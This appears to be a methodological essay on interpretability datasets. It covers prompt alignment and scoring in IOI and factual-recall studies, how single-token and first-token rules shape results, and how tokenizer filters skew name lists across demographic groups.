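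How strict to be depends on the experiment. Haklay and colleagues describe a dataset about years, built from the single template "The {} lasted from the year {} to the year {}", in which all prompts match position by position. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues required single-token names but used places such as "car dealership", so their prompts vary in length even within a template. This doesn't matter for patching, because they pair each prompt with altered versions that differ only in the names, so the two texts in each pair always line up.

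The order of the names also matters. If the right answer is always the second name in the sentence, a model could succeed by repeating that name, and the experimenter couldn't tell this apart from performing IOI. Wang and colleagues prevent this by using two versions of each template. Researchers call them ABBA and BABA, after the sequence of names in the full sentence, with A as the answer. For example, "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary" is ABBA.

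The tutorial's results show how much an unbalanced set could mislead. The average logit difference over its eight prompts is 3.55, but the average is 4.55 when the right name comes second and 2.56 when it comes first. These two averages correspond to odds of about 94 to 1 and 13 to 1. An experimenter who had used only one order would have reported either 4.55 or 2.56 as the model's performance.

On a larger set of prompts, Haklay and colleagues measured GPT-2's accuracy at 92.5% when the answer came first and 87.1% when it came second. The tutorial's opposite result doesn't show that GPT-2 generally does better when the answer comes second, because the tutorial has only four pairs of names and always keeps them in the same order. A preference for "Sid" over "Dan" therefore looks the same as a preference for the second position. The experimenter can separate the two by writing each sentence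 four times, with both orders of the names and each person as the giver.

If a dataset mixes the two orders, the prompts keep the same length, but the answer and the giver swap positions. The token after the giver's first mention is " went" in one order and " and" in the other. An average at a fixed position would then mix the two people, and a length check wouldn't reveal it. To avoid this, Haklay and colleagues split IOI into two datasets, one for each order.

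### Confirm that the model can do the task

There is no point in looking for a circuit if the model can't do the task. How well it does depends on the scoring, though. Mueller and colleagues scored their models in two ways. They first took the model's most likely next token as its answer, and then compared only the options, which in IOI are the two names:

| Model | IOI, most likely token | IOI, options only | Multiple choice, most likely token | Multiple choice, options only |
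|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 99% | 6% | 30% |

Llama 3.1 8B is the largest of these models and has the lowest IOI score on the stricter measure. It always ranks the right name above the wrong one, so its wrong answers must be other words. Some of these may be good continuations, such as " the". The logit difference ignores such words, so it is still a sensible measure. GPT-2's 30% on the multiple-choice questions, however, is little better than guessing among four options, so an experimenter would have no working behaviour to explain.

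The model should also correctly answer the altered prompts that the experimenter patches from, as long as they have a right answer. Mueller and colleagues found that their IOI models did as well on these as on the original prompts, except for the version with three different names, which has no right answer because no name repeats.

A model can do well on average and still fail on particular names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a blog post from 2024, tested GPT-2 small on every possible BABA prompt from Wang and colleagues' templates and word lists, about 9 million prompts. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.3% of them, or about 125,000. Many of the failures occurred when the giver was Lisa. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the mean logit difference between the two names was only 0.02, which is almost no preference. When she gave something to Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay,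 the mean difference was below 0.3. The larger GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large failed on less than 0.1% of the same prompts, with no obvious pattern.

These names are all single tokens, so the filter does not remove any of them. Running all the combinations, as the post recommends, takes little compute for a small model and a short list. For a longer list, the experimenter can at least compute the average for each name separately.

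It is less clear what to do with the prompts that the model gets wrong. Haklay and colleagues kept only those that it got right. This gives a cleaner picture of how the model succeeds, but the resulting circuit can't explain the errors. It also meant discarding more than a quarter of the prompts for Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy was 72% to 73%. Either way, the paper should report how many prompts were discarded and which names lost the most.

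### Questions that the filter rules out

IOI is easy to adapt to new tokenizers because there are many common first names to choose from. Other tasks have fewer suitable words, so the single-token filter starts to limit what researchers can study. For example, many answers to factual questions are longer than one token.

The greater-than task depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with two digits that make a later year. Experimenters measure success by comparing the total probability of the valid endings, those above 41, with that of the invalid ones. This works in GPT-2 because its tokenizer splits the years in the dataset into two halves, such as "17" and "41", so each possible ending is one token.

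Haklay and colleagues report 100% accuracy for GPT-2 small on this task and 0% for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and then one. A prompt that stops after "17" therefore splits the year where the tokenizer normally never would, and the model continues with blank space instead of digits. The 0% does not measure whether Llama 3 can compare years, and Haklay and colleagues left the model out of this experiment.

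An experimenter could write a version for Llama 3 in which the prompt stops after three digits. If the first year were 1741 and the second began with "174", the model would only have to predict a digit above 1, which is easier than predicting a two-digit number above 41. A difference between the two models' circuits might then come from the task rather than the models.

Mueller and colleagues had to make a similar compromise with arithmetic. GPT-2 and Llama write the answers as single tokens, while Qwen and Gemma write one token per digit, so only single-digit answers would be one token in all four models. They let Qwen and Gemma generate as many tokens as the right answer has digits, and counted only exact matches. They also limited subtraction to problems with a positive result, to keep the answers to one token where possible. This removed about half of the possible subtraction problems.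 The training set has 34,400 additions but only 17,400 subtractions, which can't be used to test how a model handles negative results.

With pronouns, the single-token filter removed the hardest part of the task. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied whether models keep using the pronoun a text has introduced for someone. In one example, the text uses "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer, and the model has to fill in the pronoun when the text returns to the technician. The original dataset covers he, she, singular they and the neopronoun xe, but the researchers dropped xe because its forms are rare in training text and tokenizers therefore seldom have single tokens for them.

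Earlier tests on the same dataset found that models were most accurate with "he", less so with "she" and "they", and least accurate with "xe". Trinley and colleagues explain 91% to 99.5% of their models' predictions as a mixture of three mechanisms: linking the pronoun to the right person, repeating the most recent pronoun, and following stereotypes about occupations. This is a strong result for the three sets they kept, but it leaves open whether the same mixture explains why models do so badly with "xe", or whether they fail for another reason, such as having to assemble the pronoun from several tokens.

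## Answers in factual-recall datasets

In IOI, the answer is always one of the names in the prompt, but in factual recall the model has to supply an answer it learned in training. For example, it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with " Paris". Researchers describe such a fact as a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Paris), which is the answer.

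A dataset of facts has separate lists for subjects and answers. Many subjects are people, places or products whose names have two or more words, so a single-token filter on subjects would remove much of the data. Answers vary far less. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, which has 20,391 subjects but only 749 different answers, and about 60 per relation. Researchers therefore usually allow subjects of any length and apply the single-token restriction, if they use one, to the answer.

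### The last token of the subject

Subjects of different lengths would put ordinary patching out of alignment. Meng and colleagues avoided this with a method they call causal tracing, which needs only one subject at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors of all the subject's tokens, so that the model tends to lose the answer.
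3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved value at one position and layer, and measure how far the probability of the answer recovers.

The noisy prompt has as many tokens as the original, however long the subject is. To average over 1,000 prompts, Meng and colleagues grouped positions by role, such as the last token of the subject or of the prompt.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single value at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs. Meng and colleagues then changed individual facts by editing the weights of one MLP layer, and the edits worked best when they targeted the last subject token.

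This position matters because it is the first where the whole name is available. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at "Space" can't depend on whether "Needle" or "Shuttle" follows. Later studies often treat the last token of the name as the place where the model gathers facts about the subject. Google DeepMind researchers, for example, found that they could read an athlete's sport from this position even though the names varied in length.

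This convention aligns prompts only at the end of the subject and the end of the prompt, rather than at every position. Experimenters can then average results across two-token and five-token names, as long as they locate the end of the subject in each prompt.

The last subject token isn't decisive for every fact. When GPT-2 XL recalled that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. For the maker of Windows Media Player it was "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was "Madame". An experiment that patches only the last subject token would miss these cases. The earlier tokens of the name would also keep information about the original subject, which later layers can read. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*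 that this leakage is one reason why replacing a single value works less well in deeper layers.

### How each dataset treats the answer

Meng and colleagues took their 1,000 prompts from facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. They let the model continue a CounterFact prompt and accepted the fact if the right answer came before any other capitalized word. They then used the text up to the answer as the prompt, so the model wasn't penalized for adding a harmless word first. For example, if the model continued "The Space Needle is in" with "downtown Seattle", the prompt would end at "downtown". They measured the probability of the "correct object token" but don't describe filtering for one-token answers. If an answer had several tokens, the probability of one token would cover only part of the answer.

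CounterFact is designed to test edits to a model's knowledge. Each record pairs the true answer with a false one from the same relation, and an edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. Meng and colleagues don't describe a one-token filter for this dataset either, so anyone who reuses it for circuit work has to choose a rule for handling multi-token answers.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used CounterFact to study what happens when a model's memory conflicts with its context, in prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". They kept only facts with one-token answers, "for the simplicity of our implementation", and only those that the model completed correctly without the false statement. The one-token restriction made it easy to follow the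 logits of the two answers through every layer and position. GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one in 96% of the prompts.

The number of facts this filter removed is unclear. Ortu and colleagues drew their prompts from 219,180 samples that met both conditions, which is ten times the number of records in CounterFact. They must have counted something other than records, perhaps the ten prompts about related subjects that come with each record.

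Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, studied the same conflict with prompts about world capitals, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They had the model write a full sentence and checked whether it contained "London" or "Warsaw". City names could therefore have any number of tokens, and their list of capitals includes "Akrotiri and Dhekelia".

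Searching the whole sentence also helped because the city often came late in it. After Yu and colleagues altered one attention head in Pythia-1.4b, 57,440 of the model's 62,992 answers began with "The capital of" and the name of the country, so the first token of those answers could not be used to tell which city the model chose.

But the one-token requirement applied again when they looked inside the model. They used direct logit attribution to find which heads favour which city, so a single token had to stand in for a name such as "Akrotiri and Dhekelia".

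Hernandez and colleagues used a third rule for their dataset of 47 relations, which range from company headquarters to the past tense of verbs. They accepted answers of any length but compared only the first token, and they removed every example that the model got wrong by this measure.

| Dataset | Size | Examples used | Rule for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts, Meng and colleagues | Not reported | 1,000 | Probability of the object token |
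| CounterFact, Meng and colleagues | 21,919 records | 7,500 for GPT-2 XL, 2,000 for GPT-J | True answer's probability against the false one's |
| World capitals, Yu and colleagues | 248 capitals | 62,992 prompts | City's name anywhere in the sentence |
| Relations, Hernandez and colleagues | 11,089 examples | 5,474 for GPT-J | First token only |
| Memory against context, Ortu and colleagues | 219,180 samples | 10,000 | One-token answers only |

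Only the dataset in the last row is strictly single-token. Results from the other datasets can still depend on a single token, as the capitals study shows, so a reader has to check the rule for each experiment, not just the dataset.

### How first-token scoring fails

First-token scoring keeps long answers in the dataset, but it can't distinguish two answers that start the same way. The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of everything that could begin with it:

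P(" New") = P(" New York") + P(" New Delhi") + P(" New Orleans") + ...

Suppose a model gives " New" a probability of 30% after "The company has its headquarters in". If " York" follows 90% of the time and " Delhi" 2%, the full names have probabilities of 27% and 0.6%. First-token scoring gives both 30%. If the right answer is New Delhi and " New" is the top token, the experimenter marks the model as correct, although it would almost certainly have written "New York".

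The logit difference also fails when one of these cities is the right answer and the other is the wrong one, because the experimenter subtracts the logit of " New" from itself. The result is always zero, so no patch can change it. Such pairs pull the average effect of every component towards zero.

A first token can also be a fragment that fits many unrelated words. Without a leading space, "Nancy" starts with the token "N" in GPT-2, so a high score for "N" would be weak evidence that the model was about to write "Nancy". Years are an extreme case in LLaMA, whose tokenizer splits them into digits, so every year from 1000 to 1999 starts with "1". Hernandez and colleagues left LLaMA out of their two relations about years for this reason.

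They also counted how many different first tokens the answers to each relation have. GPT-J, the model they used most, is a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Relation | Different answers | First tokens, GPT-J | First tokens, LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's mother | 962 | 380 | 307 |
| Person's father | 968 | 400 | 377 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 208 | 194 |
| Person's university | 69 | 37 | 35 |
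| President's birth year | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 163 | 152 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Sport a person plays | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Hernandez and colleagues give these counts as percentages and describe them as the share of answers that the first token identifies, which overstates that share. In LLaMA, all 15 birth years have the same first token, which gives 6.7%, although that token identifies none of them. The 69 university names have 37 different first tokens, which could mean that 36 names have a first token of their own and the other 33 all begin with "University".

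Their average over all 47 relations is 93% for GPT-J, partly because 26 relations have no collisions. But the average weights every relation equally, and the two relations about parents are the largest in the dataset, with 1,985 of its 9,696 factual examples.

Collisions also affect which facts are selected. GPT-J got about 206 of the 991 fathers right, with an answer counted as right if its first token matched. A model that always answered " John" would be counted as right whenever the father's name was John. GPT-J may therefore have matched some of the selected facts by chance.

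The 163 headquarters cities all have different first tokens in GPT-J, so this list avoids the problem of answers like New York and New Delhi, which share a first token. LLaMA's tokenizer produces only 152 different first tokens for the same cities. The same count can be run on any list of answers with a few lines of code.

### Which relations survive, and what follows for claims about recall

GPT-2's tokenizer never merges two words into one token, so a strict one-token filter removes every answer that contains a space, including full names of people, full dates, and most book and film titles. Countries, languages and sports pass much more often because most of them are single common words, although the filter still drops the United Kingdom and New Zealand. First-token scoring keeps longer answers, but it is least reliable for people and years. Titles would also be difficult because so many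 start with "The", but none of Hernandez and colleagues' relations has a title as its answer.

Their main experiment shows how much this selection can matter. They asked whether a model gets from a subject to an answer by a nearly linear step. For each relation, they took the vector s at the last subject token in an earlier layer and approximated the model's final vector as

βWs + b

They estimated the matrix W and the vector b from eight examples of the relation, and used one scaling constant β for the whole model. They then checked how often this formula gave the same first token as GPT-J.

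It did so for 88% of capitals, 88% of countries' languages and 76% of sports, but for only 6% of company CEOs, 7% of fathers and 14% of mothers. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that GPT-J must use something more complicated than a linear function for some relations. A researcher who had kept only capitals, languages and sports would have had good reason to conclude that recall is close to linear.

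Answer length probably isn't the cause, because the formula matched only 21% of headquarters in GPT-J even though they have no first-token collisions. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode a very large set of possible answers linearly in one layer. The number of answers can't fully explain the result, since the formula matched 93% of superlatives ("big" to "biggest"), which have 79 possible answers. But superlatives are a matter of grammar, and the answer usually resembles the subject. Among facts about the world, relations with long answers also tend to have many possible answers, so a one-token filter removes both difficulties at once.

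The scoring rule could also make the formula look more accurate than it is. The formula matched GPT-J on 64% of universities, but for many of these it may only have needed to produce "University".

The capitals study shows the risk of relying on a single relation. Yu and colleagues found an attention head in Pythia-1.4b that seemed to promote memorized answers. When they reversed and reduced its contribution, the model gave the city from the prompt 86% of the time, up from 26%, and the memorized capital 4% of the time, down from 43%. When they made the same change on CounterFact without new tuning, both kinds of answer became less common and other answers became more common. The tokens the head promotes most strongly are largely about geography, so it seems to be specialized for places rather than for memory in general. Yu and colleagues point out that CounterFact's answers also include names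 and dates.

Most of these studies also keep only facts that the model can recall. This filter overlaps with the one on tokens, because small models recall few facts with long answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on six relations in *Memory vs. Context?*, using prompts without any conflicting statement. The GPT-2 models, and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, did not correctly name the author of any of 500 books. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time.

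A researcher studying GPT-2 would therefore have had to leave out the book authors even without a one-token rule. Ministral-3 Base, a newer model from the French company Mistral, reached 78% across the six relations. If a study of such a model leaves out people, the reason is more likely to be the scoring method than poor recall.

### Recall studies from 2025 and 2026

Restricting answers to a single token is still common. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) re-examines the competition between memory and context, but only in cases where the true and false answers are one token each. The 2026 study of distributed factual retrieval mentioned earlier has a similar restriction.

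Dotsinski and Thakur (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms*", reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main findings and tested how far they extend. In Llama 3.1 8B, individual attention heads were much less specialized in facts or copying than in the original models. Some categories of prompts also skewed the results because the subject contained the right answer. Yu and colleagues give an example from CounterFact, "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by", where the model can produce the "memorized" answer by copying the first word of the subject. A filter for one-token answers doesn't catch this, since " Apple" is a single token, so the experimenter has to check separately whether each subject contains its answer.

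Results can depend on the choice of model as much as on the choice of facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early-layer MLPs are important for recall in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models. A claim about where models store facts therefore needs evidence from several model families as well as several relations.

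Fouilhé and colleagues dropped the restriction when they measured behaviour. They repeated the capitals study with 47,299 prompts and added five relations, including book authors and company founders. They scored the whole answer both by searching for it in the generated text and by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

The results varied widely across the expanded set of relations. Averaged over all the models, the memorized answer won 58% of the time for official languages and 30% for capitals, but only 7% for company founders and headquarters. Much of the gap probably reflects facts that the smaller models never learned. In the Pythia family, larger models relied more on memory for capitals (a rank correlation of 0.82 between size and memorized answers) and less for headquarters (−0.56). These correlations are rough because they come from only seven models, but testing capitals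 alone would not have shown the reversal.

Wording had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorized city with the question-and-answer prompt about capitals, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. Fouilhé and colleagues scored the full name of the city in both cases, so the answer rule doesn't explain the difference. Even with perfect scoring, a dataset that uses a single template could mislead researchers about how a model recalls facts.

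Fouilhé and colleagues returned to first tokens when they examined the models' internals. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see at which layer the true and false capitals separate. They did this only for capitals, on 500 prompts per condition, and found a clear separation only in the second half of each network. If a prompt pairs Port Louis with Port Moresby, the two first tokens are the same and the measured gap is zero at every layer. Few random pairs of capitals share a first token, so the averages are probably sound. The same analysis would be riskier for founders or authors, because many people share a first name.

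## Checking which names the filter removes

Names that pass the single-token filter can be a poor sample of the names people have. An experimenter can check this by counting the names that passed and comparing them with the ones that failed. Finding out whether the filter also changes what the experimenter learns about attention heads requires an experiment on the model.

### What to count

To audit the filter, the experimenter has to keep the list of candidate names from before filtering. For each name, they need a token count and some information about who has the name. For American names, researchers usually get this information from public records. An and Rudinger took first names from voter files and kept those with at least 200 bearers. They assigned a name to a racial or ethnic group if more than half of its bearers identified with that group, and took gender from Social Security Administration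 baby-name data. This left 5,748 names.

The labels describe names, not individuals. A name shared by several groups counts towards the largest group or drops out of the data. Many Black women have names that belong mostly to White women, so the names "associated with Black women" are only some of the names Black women have.

Audits of this kind usually count each name once, however many people have it. Common names pass the filter more often than rare ones, so the share of people whose name passes is higher than the share of names that pass. Both shares are worth reporting.

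### Nearly half a million names in 12 tokenizers

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted how many tokens each of 497,583 first names takes in 12 tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the names came from Florida's voter register of June 2022. Only 23,095 of them (4.6%) are a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 (0.8%) are a single token in all 12. The number of single-token names ranges from 4,998 in DeepSeek's tokenizer to 20,020 in the tokenizer of Aya, a multilingual model.

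Most names on such a register are rare, so these percentages say little about a list of common names. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore also studied 7,469 names that occur at least 100 times and have a clear association, with at least 70% of bearers in one racial or ethnic group and at least 70% of one gender:

| Names associated with | Number of names | One token in at least one tokenizer | One token in all 12 |
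|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The Asian groups include Pacific Islanders, and the White and Black groups exclude Hispanic people.

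Suppose an experimenter collects 100 names associated with Black women and 100 associated with White men. If a name only has to be a single token in one of the 12 tokenizers, about 12 of the first group and 65 of the second survive, so the first group's share of the list falls from 50% to 16%. If a name has to be a single token in all 12, about 1 of the first group and 15 of the second survive.

The stricter rule matters for benchmarks that cover several models, such as the one by Mueller and colleagues, whose names had to pass in four models. Adding a tokenizer can only remove names, and in Nayeem and Rafiei's data the removals skew the list further. Names associated with White men make up 19% of the 7,469 names, 35% of those that pass in at least one tokenizer, and 47% of those that pass in all 12. The share associated with Black women falls from 12% to 4% to 3%.

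### Frequency and length explain only part of the gap

Tokenizers give frequent strings their own tokens, so a gap between groups could simply reflect which names are common or short. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this with a logistic regression on the 7,469 names. It estimates how each factor affects whether a name is a single token in at least one tokenizer, holding the other factors constant.

| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
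|---|---|---|
| Frequency, one standard deviation higher (log scale) | 2.94 | 2.74 to 3.15 |
| Length, one standard deviation longer | 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Men's names compared with women's | 3.36 | 2.98 to 3.78 |
| Asian compared with White | 1.55 | 1.26 to 1.91 |
| Hispanic compared with White | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.55 |
| Black compared with White | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.50 |

An odds ratio compares odds, not percentages. If a White-associated name had a 50% chance of being a single token (odds of 1 to 1), a Black-associated name of the same frequency, length and gender would have odds of 0.42 to 1, or a 30% chance. The chance would be 32% for a matching Hispanic-associated name and 61% for an Asian-associated one.

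The result for Asian-associated names shows that the filter doesn't simply favour White names. Before the controls, the two groups pass at almost the same rate (46.4% and 47.2%). Asian names are often short, but the regression already accounts for length. The explanation may be that frequency here is the number of people in Florida with the name, while tokenizers are trained on text. A name that is rare in Florida may be common in text from the rest of the world. The same weakness applies to the other groups, so frequency in text could still explain much of the remaining gap.

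### The counts mix forms with and without a space

An IOI template needs the form " Mary", with a leading space and one capital letter. Nayeem and Rafiei's main counts are more generous. A name passes if any of eight combinations of capitalization and leading space is a single token, so one that is also an ordinary word, such as Grace, could pass as " grace". Their appendix gives a separate count for the form that IOI needs:

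| Tokenizer | Any of eight forms | Leading space and capital only |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 20,020 | 14,528 |
| GPT-5 | 13,575 | 6,769 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9,131 | 5,148 |
| GPT-4 | 8,685 | 5,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4,998 | 0 |

The stricter test removes 42% of the GPT-4 tokenizer's names and half of the GPT-5 tokenizer's. The zero for DeepSeek looks like a side effect of how the software handled the space, because otherwise not even " John" would be a single token. Anyone planning to use that model should check a few names by hand.

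The rates for each group must come from the generous test, because DeepSeek's count on the stricter test is zero, so no name could have passed that test in all 12 tokenizers. The rates are therefore too high for a template that puts the name after a space. Nayeem and Rafiei don't break the stricter count down by group, so the gap between groups could be wider or narrower with such a template. GPT-2 is not among their 12 tokenizers. Someone building an IOI dataset for GPT-2 can expect a skew in the same general direction, but has to measure its size.

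### Earlier counts for GPT-2

Two earlier studies did include GPT-2. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) took 3,757 first names from American mortgage data and birth records and counted how often each occurs in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. A name's frequency correlated strongly with its being a single token (rank correlation 0.77). The median name associated with White men occurred 13,593 times, compared with 2,142 for White women, 1,034 for Black women and 679 for Hispanic women.

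An and Rudinger reported GPT-2 figures in their appendix. They wanted up to 30 names for each combination of group and token count, and took every name they had where there were fewer than 30. For GPT-2, they ran short of single-token names in six of the eight groups:

| Names associated with | Share with one token (Wolfe and Caliskan) | One-token names found, up to 30 (An and Rudinger) |
|---|---|---|
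| White men | 53.5% | 30 |
| White women | 21.1% | 30 |
| Black men | 43.8% | 24 |
| Black women | unreliable | 12 |
| Hispanic men | 24.3% | 9 |
| Hispanic women | 8.5% | 8 |
| Asian men | 37.6% | 23 |
| Asian women | 25.0% | 10 |

Wolfe and Caliskan's table lists 54.1% of Black women's names as single tokens in GPT-2, which would be the highest rate of any group. This contradicts their caption, which gives White men's names as the most likely to be single tokens, and their discussion, which puts Black women's names among the least likely. There are only 37 names for Black women and 32 for Black men, so neither group's rate would be precise even without this contradiction.

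With BERT's tokenizer, An and Rudinger found 30 single-token names for every group, so the shortage depends on the tokenizer as well as the names. They also noticed that Asian names were often single tokens in GPT-2, and suggested that this was because the names are short. The Asian names averaged 4.40 characters, compared with 6.48 for Black names and 6.41 for Hispanic names.

These counts have the same problem with leading spaces. An and Rudinger tested names without one, as their split of "Nancy" shows, and Wolfe and Caliskan don't say whether they included one. In all three studies, White men's names are among the most likely to be single tokens and Hispanic women's are among the least likely, but none of the studies gives rates by group for GPT-2 with the leading space that names have in IOI templates.

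### Names with the same background but different token counts

A skewed list would matter less if models processed longer names the same way as single-token ones. Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 sentences and measured how much the model's internal vectors for the name changed between sentences. In GPT-2, the vectors changed less for multi-token names. The average similarity between a name's vectors in a middle layer was 0.83 for multi-token names and 0.74 for single-token ones, where 1 means no change.

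But longer names are also rarer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of rarity. Wolfe and Caliskan had also reported that rare names change more between a model's input and its later layers. Wolfe (2022) withdrew that claim in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* after finding a bug in the code. The erratum doesn't affect the token counts or the comparison across sentences.

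An and Rudinger gave models multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded, for each name, which words in the wrong answers tended to make the model choose those answers. These words differed between single-token and longer names from the same demographic group. They also differed between most groups when the names had the same number of tokens, so a list that matched names only by token count would still mix names that the model treats differently.

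Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for more variables, using 200 pairs of names, 25 for each of the eight groups. One name in each pair is a single token in all three of their main models, and the other takes two or three tokens. A typical pair would be Emily, which can be a single token, and Emilee, which splits into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei matched the two names on frequency in Florida, number of characters and strength of association with the group, and preferred pairs that start with the same letter.

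The prompts described a patient or an applicant for a fellowship, job or loan, and ended with "In one adjective, Emily seems". Nayeem and Rafiei read the model's probabilities for a short list of adjectives at an intermediate layer. They multiplied each probability by a weight for the adjective, such as 5.00 for "excellent", 0.94 for "promising" and −3.13 for "lacking", and added up the results. For patients, they gave the positive weights to words that express concern, such as "worried". They chose the adjectives and the layer using half of the pairs and measured the gap on the other half.

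A positive number in this table means that the single-token name had the higher score:

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average | Average at the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Patient | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Loan | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

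The four averages at the intermediate layer are all clearly above zero and are positive within each of the eight groups, but more than 90% of each average comes from Qwen. The gap also changes by the output, reversing for jobs and patients. In a wider test of eight models, the gap was positive in 23 of 32 combinations of model and setting at the intermediate layer, but negative in 22 of 32 at the output. Token count is therefore related to what these models compute about a person, but it is hard to predict which way it will shift an answer.

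In another experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei changed the internal vectors at the names' positions along a direction such as "more competent" or "less competent". This shifted the model's later choice between two candidates in the expected way for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama and for 195 in Ministral. Later layers can evidently use this kind of information. But the researchers made the change themselves, so the result doesn't show that splitting a name into tokens would alter the choice.

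Nayeem and Rafiei warn that they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the models' training data. Two names that are equally common in Florida can still differ in how often they appear in text. Since tokenizers give single tokens to strings that are frequent in text, the single-token name in each pair probably appeared more often in the training data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gap comes from the extra tokens or from this difference in frequency.

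### What this means for findings about heads

The evidence that filtered lists are unrepresentative is strong. Three studies using different name data found large gaps between groups, and the largest study still found them after controlling for name length and frequency in the population.

There is much less evidence on whether this changes a finding about heads, because none of the three studies traced how attention heads copy or suppress names. The nearest evidence from IOI is about behaviour, in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*. It reports failures, many with Lisa as the giver, which show that the choice of names can affect the result even among single-token names. The post doesn't examine which heads are responsible. Its author expects more trouble with uncommon, non-Western or multi-token names but didn't test any.

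One reason to expect the main findings about IOI to hold for other single-token names is that the signal about which name to avoid depends mostly on position, which is the same whichever names are used. But the name mover heads have to copy the name itself, and their copy score of over 95% is an average over the names tested. If 4% of those names came from one group, a head could fail on every name in that group and still score 96%.

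An experimenter can compare groups of names using existing metrics, by computing the copy score and logit difference separately for each group. This comparison covers only the single-token names in each group, so the experimenter needs to test separately whether the circuit works on the names that the filter removed.

Small groups of names are still usable. Eight names give 56 ordered pairs of giver and recipient, and 15 templates turn these into 840 prompts before the places and objects vary. But the prompts contain only eight names, so a confidence interval should come from resampling the names. Resampling the prompts would make the interval look far too precise.

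### A short audit to run and report

1. Save the candidate list before filtering, and say where it came from. A list of familiar English names may pass almost completely and still leave out most groups, so compare it with a broader source such as birth records.
2. Count each name's tokens in the form the template uses. If the dataset has to work for several models, record the result for each tokenizer as well as for all of them together.
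3. For each demographic group, report the number of candidates, the number that passed and the group's share of the final list. Give the pass rate both by name and by number of people. State the rule that assigns names to groups, and use categories that suit the country the names come from.
4. Compare the frequency and length of the names that passed with those of the names that failed. Use frequency in text if a suitable collection is available, because population counts can miss differences in what the model has seen.
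5. Decide whether to balance the list. Taking equal numbers from each group makes comparisons easier but limits every group to the size of the smallest. If the list stays unbalanced, report the results for each group next to the overall average.
6. Report the main measurements for each group, with the number of names behind each figure. For IOI, these are the logit difference, the share of prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name, and the copy score of the name mover heads.
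7. Publish the names that failed along with the ones that passed, so that other researchers can test the circuit on them.

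## How models assemble and copy names of several tokens

A model that reads " Emily" as one token starts with a vector for the whole name, and training can store what the model learns about the name in that vector. The tokenizer may split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee", so the model starts with two vectors for pieces that other names may also contain. It has to combine the pieces before it can treat the name as a unit. To write the name, it must also produce them in order.

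This could matter from the first step of the IOI circuit, where duplicate token heads detect the repeated name. If the two people in a sentence have different names that both end in "lee", a head that compares single tokens would match them at the last piece. To tell the names apart there, the model also needs information from the first piece.

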